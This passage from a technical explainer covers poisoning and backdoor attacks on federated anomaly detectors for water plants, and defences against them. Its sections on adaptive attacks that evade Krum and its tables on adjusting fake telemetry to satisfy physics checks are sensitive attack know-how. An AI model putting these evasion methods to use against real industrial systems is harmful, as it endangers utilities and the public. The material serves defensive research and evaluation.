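With the median, the crude attack has no more effect than the discreet one, because the median depends on how many values are low, not on how low they are. The trimmed mean limits the attack in the same way if the coordinator removes enough values. If the coordinator allows for two attackers and there are three, one −10 stays in the average.

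Clipping only weakens the crude attack, since the three false values still shift the shared value in the wrong direction. It works better against a lone attacker who enlarges an update to replace the whole model. In the earlier example, a limit of 0.30 would cut the effect of plant 7's +3.00 update on the shared value from 0.30 to 0.03. The coordinator has to know roughly how large an honest update is, because a limit that is too low slows training and one that is too high lets an attacker shift the model further.

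In their basic form, the median and the trimmed mean count every plant equally, and both need an honest majority. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, also assumed that all nodes draw their records from the same distribution. For training problems with a single, clearly defined best solution, they showed that no rule can reduce the error in the parameters below roughly

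$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{r\,n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of dishonest nodes and $r$ is the number of records at each node. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which would be there without an attack. The first is the harm that attackers can do even under the best possible rule. It shrinks as the plants collect more data, because the honest updates then agree more closely and a false one has less room to hide.

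The formula is only a guide for the water plants, because training an autoencoder is not such a well-behaved problem. The assumption about the data is a bigger difficulty. If two plants have different pumps, collecting a longer history from each will not make their updates agree.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which compares whole updates and keeps only one of them. The coordinator first decides how many dishonest nodes, $f$, it wants to withstand. For each update it then adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it, the set $N_i$:

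$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

The coordinator uses the update with the lowest score as the combined update. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires $n \ge 2f+3$, so with ten plants it covers three dishonest ones but not four. A modified version of the method in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) withstands any dishonest minority, or up to four of the ten.

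In the crude attack above, each −10 scores about 356 and each honest 1.0 scores 0.06, so Krum picks 1.0. In the discreet attack, 0.8 and 0.9 tie for the lowest score at 0.05, and Krum chooses the node with the lower identification number. The 0.8 scores this well because all three attackers sent it. If Krum chooses an attacker's node, that node's update replaces everyone else's in every parameter, whereas under the median an attacker can only shift each parameter slightly.

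The guarantee also requires the honest updates to lie close together. For ten plants and one attacker, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires their typical distance from the true gradient to be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. With three attackers the limit is about a ninth. The gradient gets shorter as the model improves, but the differences between plants remain, so a federation that meets the condition at the start of training may fail it later.

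Krum also throws away nine of the ten plants' work in every round. Multi-Krum, a common variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates instead.

### A trusted reference, or a penalty for similarity

All the rules so far judge updates mainly by comparing them with one another, or by their size. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the coordinator a small, clean dataset of its own. In each round it trains on this data and obtains a reference update, $\Delta_0$. Each node then receives a trust score that depends on the angle between its update and the reference:

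$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr)$$

An update in exactly the same direction scores 1, one at an angle of 60 degrees scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more scores 0. The coordinator rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\, \Delta_i$$

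FLTrust doesn't need a majority of honest nodes. With fewer than 100 reference examples and 60% of the nodes under an attacker's control, the model misread 4% of handwritten digits, the same share as with plain averaging and no attack. The attacker knew FLTrust's rule and had optimised the false updates against it.

The method works only if the reference data resemble the federation's data as a whole. A water federation could use recordings from a testbed or from a plant whose owner agrees to share them. If no plant in that reference set disinfects with ozone, an honest update about ozone equipment may receive a low trust score because of its direction. An attacker who trains mostly on genuine telemetry and adds a few recordings of an attack may score quite well, because most of the update reflects the genuine data.

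Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, started from a different suspicion. Sybil nodes all work towards the same goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do. Their rule, FoolsGold, adds up each node's updates over all rounds so far into a history, $H_i$, and reduces the node's influence if its history points the same way as another's. In simplified form, the weight is

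$$w_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Two Sybil nodes with a similarity of 0.98 would each keep a weight of 0.02, while a plant whose highest similarity to any other node is 0.3 would keep 0.7. The rule's main advantage is that the number of Sybil nodes doesn't matter.

Fung and colleagues showed the need for a defence by training a model with ten honest nodes, each holding images of only one digit. One Sybil node that labelled 1s as 7s made the undefended model misread 35.9% of 1s. Two Sybil nodes raised this to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest node that had any 1s.

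Krum is designed for honest nodes that send similar updates, and FoolsGold for honest nodes whose updates differ. Two water plants built by the same contractor to the same design might send nearly identical honest updates and lose most of their weight under FoolsGold. A lone attacker keeps its weight because no other attacker is sending similar updates.

FoolsGold also compares every pair of nodes, which means 45 comparisons for ten plants but about 50 million for ten thousand smart meters. FoolsGold, Krum and the median all require the coordinator to have access to each individual update, so they don't work unmodified with secure aggregation.

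### Why careful attackers get through

The discreet attack does more damage to a parameter on which the honest plants disagree than it did in the earlier example, where it only slowed a change they agreed on. Suppose the seven honest plants send −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so their average is zero and the parameter should stay where it is. If three attackers send −0.3, the median becomes −0.15, and the parameter will move by about that much in every round until the honest plants' updates begin to counteract the shift. The plain mean would have moved it by only 0.09.

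None of the attackers' values is an outlier, so no rule that looks for outliers can remove them. The possible harm depends on how spread out the honest values are. If they had been ten times closer together, the same attack would have moved the median by 0.015.

The first attacks designed this way appeared soon after the rules. Fang and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker knows the rule and looks for the false updates that push its result furthest in the wrong direction. When Cao and colleagues ran the version designed for Krum, the model's error rate on handwritten digits rose from 10% to 90%, which is no better than guessing. Other early attacks, such as LIE and Min-Max, did not require knowledge of the rule but assumed that the attackers shared information.

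Newer attacks need less. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, gave their attacker control of one node out of ten, with no knowledge of the rule or of the other updates. Its aim was a backdoor that made the model misclassify images with a small white square in the corner. The attacker learns from the shared model that the coordinator sends back:

1. It trains several small models of its own, some with the backdoor and some without, and a classifier that tells the two kinds apart by their outputs.
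2. After each round, it runs images with the white square through the new shared model. The classifier estimates whether the last false update got into the average.
3. If the update seems to have been left out, the attacker makes the next one resemble the shared model more closely. If it got in, the attacker gives the backdoor more weight.

In the third step, the attacker trains with the loss $L_{\text{backdoor}} + \alpha_t L_{\text{distance}}$. The factor $\alpha_t$ is one minus the average success estimate over the last few rounds, so the attacker puts less weight on camouflage as the attack succeeds. The table gives the share of marked images that the final model misclassified as the attacker intended.

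| Rule | Clothing images, ordinary attack | Clothing images, adaptive attack | Colour photographs, ordinary attack | Colour photographs, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.2% | not tested | 50.6% | not tested |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
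| FoolsGold | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

Krum looked almost perfect against the ordinary attack but failed completely against the adaptive one. When Krum selects a false update, that update becomes the new shared model. The median and the trimmed mean did worse than Krum against the ordinary attack but better against the adaptive one, partly because they mix values from different nodes and so give the attacker a less clear signal. FoolsGold barely helped, as expected with a single attacker.

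McGaughey and colleagues tried three distance measures and reported the best one for each rule, which a real attacker couldn't have known in advance, so their results somewhat overstate the attack's success. But with one measure used throughout, the backdoor still worked on 100% of the marked photographs under Krum and 83% under Multi-Krum.

On the colour photographs, with the ordinary attack, Krum also reduced the model's accuracy on normal images to 47.9%, compared with 62.1% under plain averaging. A plant that switched to Krum would have blocked a simple backdoor but ended up with a much worse model.

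The attack in *XFED* removes the need for compromised nodes to communicate with each other. Each one computes an honest update and then shifts it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the shift on how much the shared model has changed from round to round, which late in training is similar to the distance between honest updates. Malware that infected three water plants through the same supplier could do this at each plant without sending suspicious messages between them.

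Accuracy on handwritten digits was about 95% before the attack. With 20% of the nodes compromised, it fell by 81 percentage points under plain averaging, 12 under the median, 15 under the trimmed mean, 12.5 under Multi-Krum, 36 under FoolsGold and 7 under FLTrust. These filtering rules are therefore well worth using, even against an attack designed to evade them. FLTrust was the most effective, but it needs a reference dataset at the server, and the paper objects that federated learning is supposed to work without any data there. This is less of a problem for ten utilities that can agree on a reference dataset than for a phone company.

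All these digits were spread evenly across the nodes, as were McGaughey and colleagues' images, so honest updates were about as similar as they ever get, which is the easiest case for a filter.

### Honest plants that look like attackers

Suppose one parameter matters only for detecting faults in ozone equipment, which two of the ten water plants have. In each round, those two send +1.0 and the other eight send 0. The plain mean raises the parameter by 0.2 per round. The median, or a trimmed mean that removes two values at each end, leaves it at zero however long the training lasts. The shared detector then never learns to detect ozone faults, even though nobody has attacked the system.

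Krum would probably choose an update from one of the eight plants without ozone, because those plants resemble one another. The plant with the rare fault sends the unusual update, so a filter that excludes that update removes the data the federation most lacks.

Blanchard and colleagues list a biased distribution of data, along with stalled processes, among the possible causes of Byzantine behaviour. This makes sense for a data centre that has divided one dataset among its own machines, because a machine with unusual data has gone wrong. At a water plant, however, unusual data may be correct, so this definition can count an honest node as Byzantine.

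*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) reports that detectors based on distances or clusters often raise false alarms when participants differ substantially. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that severely uneven data can greatly weaken robust rules such as centred clipping, which is related to norm clipping and limits how far an update may lie from a reference point. An industrial example is Ahmmed and colleagues' 3D-printing experiment, in which the filter excluded an honest factory along with the dishonest one.

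Filtering sometimes reduces accuracy more than the attack does. In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) trained an intrusion detector on very unevenly divided network traffic while dishonest nodes mislabelled harmless records. Plain averaging still reached 97% accuracy, but the trimmed mean and FLTrust fell to 46% and 47%. Attacks make up 47% of the records, so a detector that flagged every record would score about the same. The two rules probably did worse because they suppressed unusual but honest updates.

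Plain averaging is not the answer either. When the dishonest nodes enlarged their updates instead, it fell to 45%.

Grouping similar plants and filtering within each group would make honest updates easier to compare, but the groups soon become too small. Krum needs at least five members to withstand one attacker. In a group of two ozone plants, the coordinator cannot tell from the updates alone which one is fraudulent. In a federation of ten, it can at least hold back a suspicious update while someone phones the plant to ask whether it has installed new equipment.

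### PenTiDef and SecureDyn-FL

Recent defences for industrial networks try to distinguish malicious updates from unusual ones by looking at something other than the raw distance between updates. *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) examines the second-to-last layer of each node's neural network, where the network has turned its input into general features. The method relies on honest models developing similar features even when they are trained on different traffic. An autoencoder compresses this layer, and a similarity score called centred kernel alignment compares it with the same layer of the shared model. A clustering method then splits the nodes into two groups by score, and only the larger group's models enter the average.

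SecureDyn-FL also considers how updates change over time. A trusted auditor sorts updates into clusters and measures how far each one is from the centre of its cluster, relative to the cluster's spread. It then checks how much this distance has changed since the previous round. A plant that is always unusual in the same way therefore looks less suspicious than one that suddenly changes. The auditor accepts, down-weights or rejects each update, so a moderately unusual plant keeps some influence.

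| | PenTiDef | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIC-IDS2018 and Edge-IIoTset, two collections of network traffic | N-BaIoT (traffic from nine infected consumer devices) and TON_IoT |
| Simulated nodes | 20 | 20 |
| Share of attackers | 10% to 40% | 10% to 50% |
| Result with uneven data and the most attackers | 0.88 to 0.95 against attacks on the whole model | 96.7% accuracy against attacks on the whole model |
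| Same test without a defence | 0.37 to 0.44 | 76.1% accuracy |
| Attack designed to evade this defence | None | None |

The last row matters most, given what happened to Krum. Phan and colleagues tested attacks designed for Krum and the median, but none designed for PenTiDef, and they leave adaptive and colluding attackers to future work. Soomro and colleagues say their auditor can catch adaptive attacks, but their threat model excludes them, along with collusion between nodes. An attacker who knew about the auditor could poison their own updates by the same small amount from the first round, avoiding any sudden change. Zheng and Chen's attack, which keeps each update within the range of the node's own honest ones, would be a natural test.

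PenTiDef's scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify which of its four measures the tables show. With uneven data, the undefended federation did about as badly with 10% attackers (0.36 to 0.51) as with 40%. Part of its poor score may therefore come from the uneven data or the training setup, in which case not all of PenTiDef's improvement over it would come from stopping the attack. Two earlier defences in the same test, FLARE and FedCC, scored between 0.83 and 0.92 with 40% attackers, so PenTiDef's advantage over them is modest.

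PenTiDef could also exclude honest plants, because its clustering step always looks for two groups, even when there are no attackers. In a federation of ten honest water plants, it would usually drop those whose features least resemble the shared model's, probably including the ozone plants. When Phan and colleagues made the data uneven, honest nodes' similarity scores fell by about 0.1, though malicious nodes still scored lower.

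SecureDyn-FL coped with half the nodes being dishonest, which no majority rule can do. This may be because, in the paper's theoretical analysis, the auditor trains on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. A real federation would have few real examples of fraudulent updates and would have to simulate them, so the auditor could still miss an attack that nobody anticipated. The members would also have to find an auditor they all trust.

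Both studies tested detectors of malicious network traffic. Nijsse and colleagues used recordings from a water testbed, which is closer to the running example, to compare seven ways of combining updates.

### Federations without a coordinator

In a peer-to-peer federation, each plant has to filter its neighbours' models itself. It can use the same rules, but it has far fewer models to compare. A plant with three neighbours has four, including its own. Krum needs five to withstand a single attacker. The median of four can withstand one attacker but not two. Even if only two of ten plants are dishonest, both may easily be neighbours of the same honest plant, and half of the models it compares then come from dishonest plants.

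Dishonest plants also have more ways to hide. One can send a different model to each neighbour, and the neighbours won't notice unless they compare what they received. Sybil nodes can connect to different honest plants, so that no plant receives two suspiciously similar models. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adapts FoolsGold's similarity penalty to decentralized networks in a system called SybilWall. The system is also meant to avoid the storage and computation needed to keep every node's model in one place and compare all pairs.

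Unlike a coordinator, a plant owns real data, so it can test each neighbour's model on its own telemetry before mixing it in. This would expose a model that had become generally worse, but probably not one with a backdoor.

PenTiDef replaces the coordinator with a blockchain. The nodes submit their models to a small network of six machines run by three organisations, and a program on that network applies the filter. The filter receives all 20 models at once, so it avoids the problem of small neighbourhoods. The members still have to trust the three organisations not to collude, and the machines that check the models can see them.

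Phan and colleagues ran the whole system on one computer, where the blockchain processed 10,000 transactions without a failure. However, they expect its overhead to become noticeable with hundreds of devices. For ten utilities that train overnight, speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The blockchain also keeps a permanent record of which plants' models the filter accepted in each round, which could help the utilities work out how far back to go for a clean copy after an attack.

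## Can the data and training behind an update be checked?

The coordinator cannot tell from an update what telemetry a plant trained on. If an intruder feeds invented readings to the plant's training software, the resulting update may look ordinary.

In September 2026 Nijsse and colleagues proposed checking the telemetry instead. An attacker can easily invent a plausible reading for one sensor, but it is harder to do so for a tank and all its pipes because the level and the flows have to agree. A coordinator could refuse any update whose training data break such physical rules.

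### Tanks, pumps and tolerances

A process invariant is a physical relation between measurements that holds in normal operation. Engineers have long used invariants to monitor running plants. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two kinds used at SWaT, the scaled-down treatment plant. One links a valve's state to a flow meter's reading, and the other links a tank's level to the water entering and leaving it.

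Nijsse and colleagues use the same two kinds. A running pump should pass roughly its usual flow, $\bar f$, and a stopped pump should pass none. If $F$ is the measured flow and $s$ is 1 when the pump is on and 0 when it is off, the discrepancy is

$$r = F - s\bar f$$

The check skips readings taken while a pump or valve is switching. For a tank with cross-section $A$, the level should change over a short interval $\Delta t$ by

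$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta t}{A}\,(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 2 m², the plant records a row of readings every five seconds, and the rule tolerates a discrepancy of 0.9 mm:

| Row | Inflow (m³/h) | Outflow (m³/h) | Expected change | Recorded change | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal filling | 3.6 | 1.8 | +1.25 mm | +1.50 mm | 0.25 mm |
| Tank drains while a false level reading stays constant | 0 | 3.6 | −2.50 mm | 0 mm | 2.50 mm |
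| The same attack, adjusted to fit the rule | 0 | 3.6 | −2.50 mm | −1.65 mm | 0.85 mm |

The unadjusted attack breaks the rule, but the adjusted version passes. The adjusted version shows the level falling at two-thirds of the true rate, so a detector trained on it learns to ignore a weaker deception than the attacker wanted. This deception is still serious because a discrepancy of 0.85 mm every five seconds adds up to 61 cm in an hour, and the check treats each row separately, so it does not detect the total.

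Software finds the rules in a recording that contains no attacks. It looks for pumps and valves whose states divide a flow meter's readings into distinct groups, and it fits each tank's level changes to the flow readings by linear regression. A separate part of the recording sets the tolerance for each rule:

$$\varepsilon = 1.5 \times Q_{0.999}(|r|)$$

Here $Q_{0.999}$ is the value that 99.9% of the normal discrepancies stay below. In the example it would be 0.6 mm.

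Real telemetry occasionally breaks the rules, so the coordinator rejects a batch only if more than 1% of its rows break at least one rule.

### Four testbeds and ten nodes

Nijsse and colleagues tried the check on four sets of recordings:

| Testbed | Process | Recording | Nodes (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Six-stage water treatment plant | 7 normal days, 4 with attacks | 10 (3) |
| WADI | Water distribution network | 14 normal days, 2 with attacks | 10 (3) |
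| BATADAL | Simulated city network with 7 tanks and 11 pumps | One year, hourly | 5 (2) |
| HAI | Boiler, steam turbine and water treatment, partly simulated | Used only to test the rules | None |

For SWaT, the researchers split half of the normal recording into ten shards of about six and a half hours each and gave one to each node. All ten nodes could share one set of rules because the data came from one plant. Real utilities would need separate rules for each plant, and somebody would have to make sure the recording used to make those rules was clean.

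The malicious nodes spliced recordings of real attacks into a quarter of their rows and labelled them as normal. They repeated these passages until the passages filled half of each training batch. In other runs they fabricated data, for example with a "channel roll" that shifted the pump and valve records by five minutes, so that every channel kept realistic values but at the wrong times.

The check rejected every fabrication of this kind on SWaT and BATADAL. A channel roll broke the rules in 28% to 97% of rows, depending on the testbed. None of the 25 honest shards failed, and the worst broke the rules in 0.51% of its rows. This is encouraging, but 25 shards from three sites is a small sample. Even if the shards were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rejection rate of 11% for honest shards.

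The workable range for the limit is also narrow. At 0.5% the check would have rejected an honest shard, and at 2% it would have accepted nearly every batch from an attacker who knew the rules.

### How much damage the check prevented

The main test assumed such an attacker, which adjusted its sensor readings step by step until the batch fitted or 30 attempts had failed. The attacker did not change the pump and valve states, because that would have made the fabrication obvious.

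The researchers measured targeted recall, the share of readings from the attacker's chosen attacks that set off the alarm. The table shows how much the replayed attacks lowered targeted recall under seven rules for combining updates, and how much of that loss disappeared with nine invariants in force. It covers only runs in which the unadjusted attack lowered targeted recall by at least one percentage point.

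| Combining rule | Malicious updates accepted, no check | Recall lost, no check | Loss avoided because the attacker adjusted its data | Loss avoided with adjustment and rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 11.7 points | 59% | 82% |
| Median | 100% | 6.2 points | 50% | 68% |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 8.2 points | 75% | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 7.0 points | 59% | 77% |
| FLTrust | 22% | 2.2 points | 47% | 63% |
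| FoolsGold | 66% | 10.6 points | −14% | 5% |
| Krum | 0% | 8.4 points | 0% | 29% |

Krum accepted no malicious updates. Its loss came from the honest updates it happened to select, because some honest updates produce a worse detector than others.

Across the first five rules combined, the check removed 78% of the damage (95% interval 57% to 97%). 55% of the damage disappeared because the attacker had to distort its data to comply, and rejecting the batches that still failed accounted for the rest of the reduction. The check removed all the damage in runs where it excluded all three attackers, and 19% to 40% in runs where it excluded none.

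The 78% figure leaves out FoolsGold, for which the benefit was too erratic to measure. The figure also depends on which invariants the plant uses. An initial set of five covered 12 of SWaT's 35 recorded attacks. An attack counted as covered if more than 1% of its rows broke an invariant. With those five, rejection added no reliable benefit beyond the distortion.

The set of nine covered 20 attacks. The researchers loosened the criteria for finding rules after the first set missed a ten-hour attack that drained water from the ultrafiltration stage, so they partly fitted the larger set to the attacks they then tested it on. That one attack accounts for most of the rise in covered attack rows, from 10% to 82%. An audit by Cho, which Nijsse and colleagues cite, found that mined invariants flagged 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Coverage would probably be closer to that at a plant that has never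 recorded an attack.

The check does not detect nodes that train on honest data and then alter the update, and all such nodes passed it. FLTrust limited the loss from altered updates to 1.5 points or less, whereas FedAvg lost 7.1 points when attackers reversed their updates and 8.8 when they enlarged them. A federation would need both the check and a defence such as FLTrust.

### Why overall F1 hid the damage

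Under FedAvg, the harm done by the malicious nodes was not visible in the detector's F1 score, which was 0.771 when only the seven honest nodes trained it and 0.773 when the three malicious nodes joined in with replayed attacks. Targeted recall fell from 19.8% to 13.3%, averaged over all 20 runs.

F1 covers the whole test recording, and the detector's performance hardly changed outside the few chosen attacks. A long attack that the detector still catches can easily outweigh several short ones it now misses.

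Even without poisoning, the detector missed four-fifths of the readings from the chosen attacks, so the poisoning made an already weak detector worse.

Cruder contamination does lower F1. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT data without federated learning. They added randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the normal training data. The F1 score of an autoencoder that reads sequences fell from 0.881 to 0.440. The added readings came from the whole range of attacks, and there were no honest partners to dilute them.

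The choice of detector made a large difference. An autoencoder that reads one moment at a time declined more gradually, to 0.566 at 10% contamination. A detector based on principal component analysis, a much simpler method of compressing data, started at 0.813 and never fell by more than 0.045. Ozbek and colleagues calibrated every alarm threshold on clean data, which a plant with a compromised historian might not have.

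### Adjusted batches and missing meters

With nine invariants, 38 of the 60 batches that attackers had adjusted (63%) still passed. With five, 51 passed. Some of the adjusted data looked absurd, such as a flow meter reading of −62 m³/h, which a simple limit on each sensor's range would have caught. But the attacker in this test only looked for the smallest change that satisfied the invariants. An attacker who searched for the most harmful data that satisfied them, and also disguised the resulting update, would be more dangerous, and Nijsse and colleagues leave that case open.

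An attacker can also get past physics checks by cutting genuine normal telemetry into pieces and reordering them. The spliced data obeys the physics everywhere except at the joins, so only 0.12% to 0.36% of rows broke a rule.

Poorly metered plants gain little from these checks. WADI doesn't measure all the water its consumers draw, so the software found seven pump and valve rules but no reliable tank balance. Those rules covered 3 of 14 attacks. They also missed 23.5% of batches in which the attacker had increased every flow by 30%, while the tank balances on SWaT caught all such batches.

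The check did not help on HAI, the boiler and turbine testbed. HAI's pumps and valves rarely switched during normal operation, and heat and steam don't follow the simple balance of a water tank, so the software found only three weak invariants and every batch passed. A wind farm or a machine shop would need different invariants, perhaps relating wind speed to power or motor current to cutting force, and the water results don't show how well those would work.

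### Proving compliance without showing the telemetry

If the plants sent their telemetry to the coordinator for checking, they would give up the secrecy that led them to federate. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Performance Evaluation of zk-SNARK Protocols for Privacy-Preserving Sensor Data Verification* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that proves its temperature is within a safe range without disclosing the exact temperature.

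Programmers translate the statement to be proved into a long list of equations. The plant's computer uses its secret readings to solve them and produces a short proof that it has a solution. Without a solution, the computer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the coordinator would accept.

The prototype by Nijsse and colleagues works like this:

1. The plant computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each of the 1,024 rows in its batch. It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. This final hash, the Merkle root, would change if anyone altered a single row.
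2. The plant sends the 32-byte root to the coordinator, which commits it to that batch.
3. After every plant has committed, the coordinator issues a random number that selects 32 rows.
4. The plant proves that those rows belong to the batch and that at most one of them breaks a rule.
5. The coordinator verifies the proof, and leaves the plant out of the round if verification fails.

Producing the proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 GB of memory on an Apple laptop processor. The proof is 806 bytes, and the coordinator verifies it in 0.29 seconds. A machine beside the historian could easily produce such a proof, although a small gateway might not have enough memory.

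Sampling makes the prototype more lenient than the full check. If a fraction $v$ of the rows break a rule, the chance that no more than one of them turns up in the sample is about

$$(1-v)^{32} + 32\,v\,(1-v)^{31}$$

A batch from the replayed attack, with 23% of its rows in violation, has a 0.2% chance of passing the check, which matches the 99.8% detection rate in the researchers' simulations. A batch with 5% of its rows in violation, five times the permitted share, would pass 52% of the time. Honest batches failed 1.5% of the time, so ten honest plants training for 25 rounds would lose about four contributions in total.

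These proofs have some practical drawbacks. A failed proof doesn't show which rule the data broke, so the plant has to find the fault itself. The coordinator also learns the numbers in the rules and could use them to estimate things like a tank's cross-section. Kuznetsov and colleagues explain that the proof method, Groth16, needs a trusted setup for each set of equations. Anyone who kept the secret values from that setup could forge proofs. A plant that replaced a pump would need new rules and a new setup.

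The most serious weakness is that the prototype does not check whether an update was trained on the committed batch. Plant 7 can commit to honest telemetry, prove that the telemetry obeys the rules, and then send an update trained on something else. The 78% reduction in damage assumes that no node does this. Without this check, the prototype stops only attackers who can corrupt the stored data but not the training machine.

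### Proofs of training

In principle, the plant could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it started from the shared model, trained on the committed batch and arrived at this update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for language models. It fails if the trainer swaps in a forbidden record or skips a training step.

Proving that training was done correctly is difficult because training involves so much arithmetic. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), an early method was practical for logistic regression, a very simple model, but did not address the scale of deep networks. A later system, Kaizen, handles neural networks and merges the proofs for many training steps into one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition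 network.

A node in the SWaT experiment takes about 74 training steps per round, since it goes through 4,734 rows twice in batches of 128. If each step took 15 minutes to prove, proving one round would take more than 18 hours. But *zkDL* (2023) reports proving a step in less than a second on a graphics processor, for a network with ten million parameters. At that speed, proving a round would take just over a minute.

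The water detector appears to have only about 100,000 parameters, based on the size of its updates, so proving its training steps should take less computation than either figure suggests. Nijsse and colleagues call proofs of training computationally prohibitive, which is true of large models but may be too pessimistic for a detector this small. They did not try such proofs, and an operator would still have to install suitable hardware at every plant.

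To avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained, Liang and colleagues prove how well it performs. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the model's performance on that data. For models with more than a billion parameters, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. This does not solve the water plants' problem, because a coordinator that can see an update can already run its own tests, and such tests easily miss a blind spot.

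### Spot audits

An auditor can also repeat the training. The plant hands over the batch and the starting model for a randomly chosen round, and the auditor checks that the batch matches the committed root and that training on it gives the same update. This takes little computing time, since a complete 25-round run of the water federation took 17 seconds on a laptop.

If the auditor checks each round with probability $q$, an attacker who cheats in $m$ rounds escapes detection with probability $(1-q)^m$. At $q = 0.1$, an attacker who cheats in all 25 rounds has a 7% chance of escaping, but one who cheats only once has a 90% chance. The auditor should therefore always check the last round, when a single fraudulent update does the most lasting harm.

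Two computers may round numbers differently, so the repeated training may not give exactly the same result. The auditor has to allow some deviation, which a cheat can try to exploit. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a scheme in which the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model as evidence that it did the work. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then showed how to fake such evidence with a fraction of the computation earlier methods needed. However, those attacks were meant to pass off a stolen model as the attacker's own, and they relied on loose verification. An auditor who repeats every step of a small detector's training leaves much less room for such fakes.

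*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) directly addresses the rounding problem. In one of its comparisons, training took 11 seconds and the audit 13.5. The method relies on a trusted third party who sees the training data, which is the main drawback for the water plants. Competing companies might not accept this, but ten utilities that already report to the same regulator could let the regulator's laboratory do the audit.

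### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps even the machine's administrator from reading or changing what runs in a protected area of the processor. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded there. Like a TPM's boot measurements, this measurement usually doesn't cover the data the software processes later.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) adds a signed record for every step, containing hashes of the input data, the code and the output. An auditor can follow these records from the training data to the update and then to the shared model, because the output hash of one step has to match the input hash of the next. If the chain for plant 7 began with the same telemetry that the plant had proved compliant, it would link that telemetry to the update, which the water prototype doesn't do.

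ExclaveFL works with NVIDIA FLARE and slowed training by less than 12%. Its full design requires changes to the processor's firmware, so Guo and colleagues tested a version with slightly weaker guarantees on existing AMD server processors.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses Raspberry Pi computers, whose ARM processors have a protected area called TrustZone. A recorder inside TrustZone logs the path the training program takes and any changes to the data, settings, gradients and model. The server compares the signed log with what honest training would produce.

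The recorder added 9% to 20% to the training time, and the server needed less than 7 milliseconds to verify a log. When nodes had uneven data, backdoor attacks succeeded 59% to 93% of the time against the median and never against the recorder. The attackers in these tests redirected the program to a malicious training routine or replaced its update, both of which the recorder checks for. The recorder would treat false telemetry already in the historian when training began like any other data.

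The owner of a machine also has more ways to attack a TEE than an intruder on the network does. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack exposed encrypted data while programs were running. AMD plans no fix because it does not count physical attacks among the threats its product should withstand.

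Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker who extracts a signing key from a TEE can produce false evidence, so their full design keeps such keys out of reach of software. For the water plants, a TEE is a good defence against someone who has broken into plant 7 over the internet, but a weaker one against a dishonest company that owns the server and can open the case.

### Signed sensor data

None of these methods establishes that the telemetry came from real sensors. Nijsse and colleagues conclude that cryptographic provenance, a verifiable record of where each reading originated, is needed to address spliced recordings and replayed attacks that happen to obey the invariants. Sensors or nearby gateways could sign their readings together with the time. Reordered telemetry would then have timestamps out of sequence, and invented telemetry would lack valid signatures.

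Verifying signatures inside a zero-knowledge proof is slow. Kuznetsov and colleagues needed 223 seconds to prepare the calculation for one common type of signature and another 48 seconds to produce the proof. At that rate, 32 sampled rows would take well over two hours. The gateway could instead sign the Merkle root of the whole batch. The root reveals none of the readings, so the coordinator could check that signature outside the proof, in about a millisecond.

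Like attestation by a gateway, a signature doesn't show whether the readings were true when they reached the signing device. Signing closer to the process helps, but someone with physical access to the sensor can still tamper with it.

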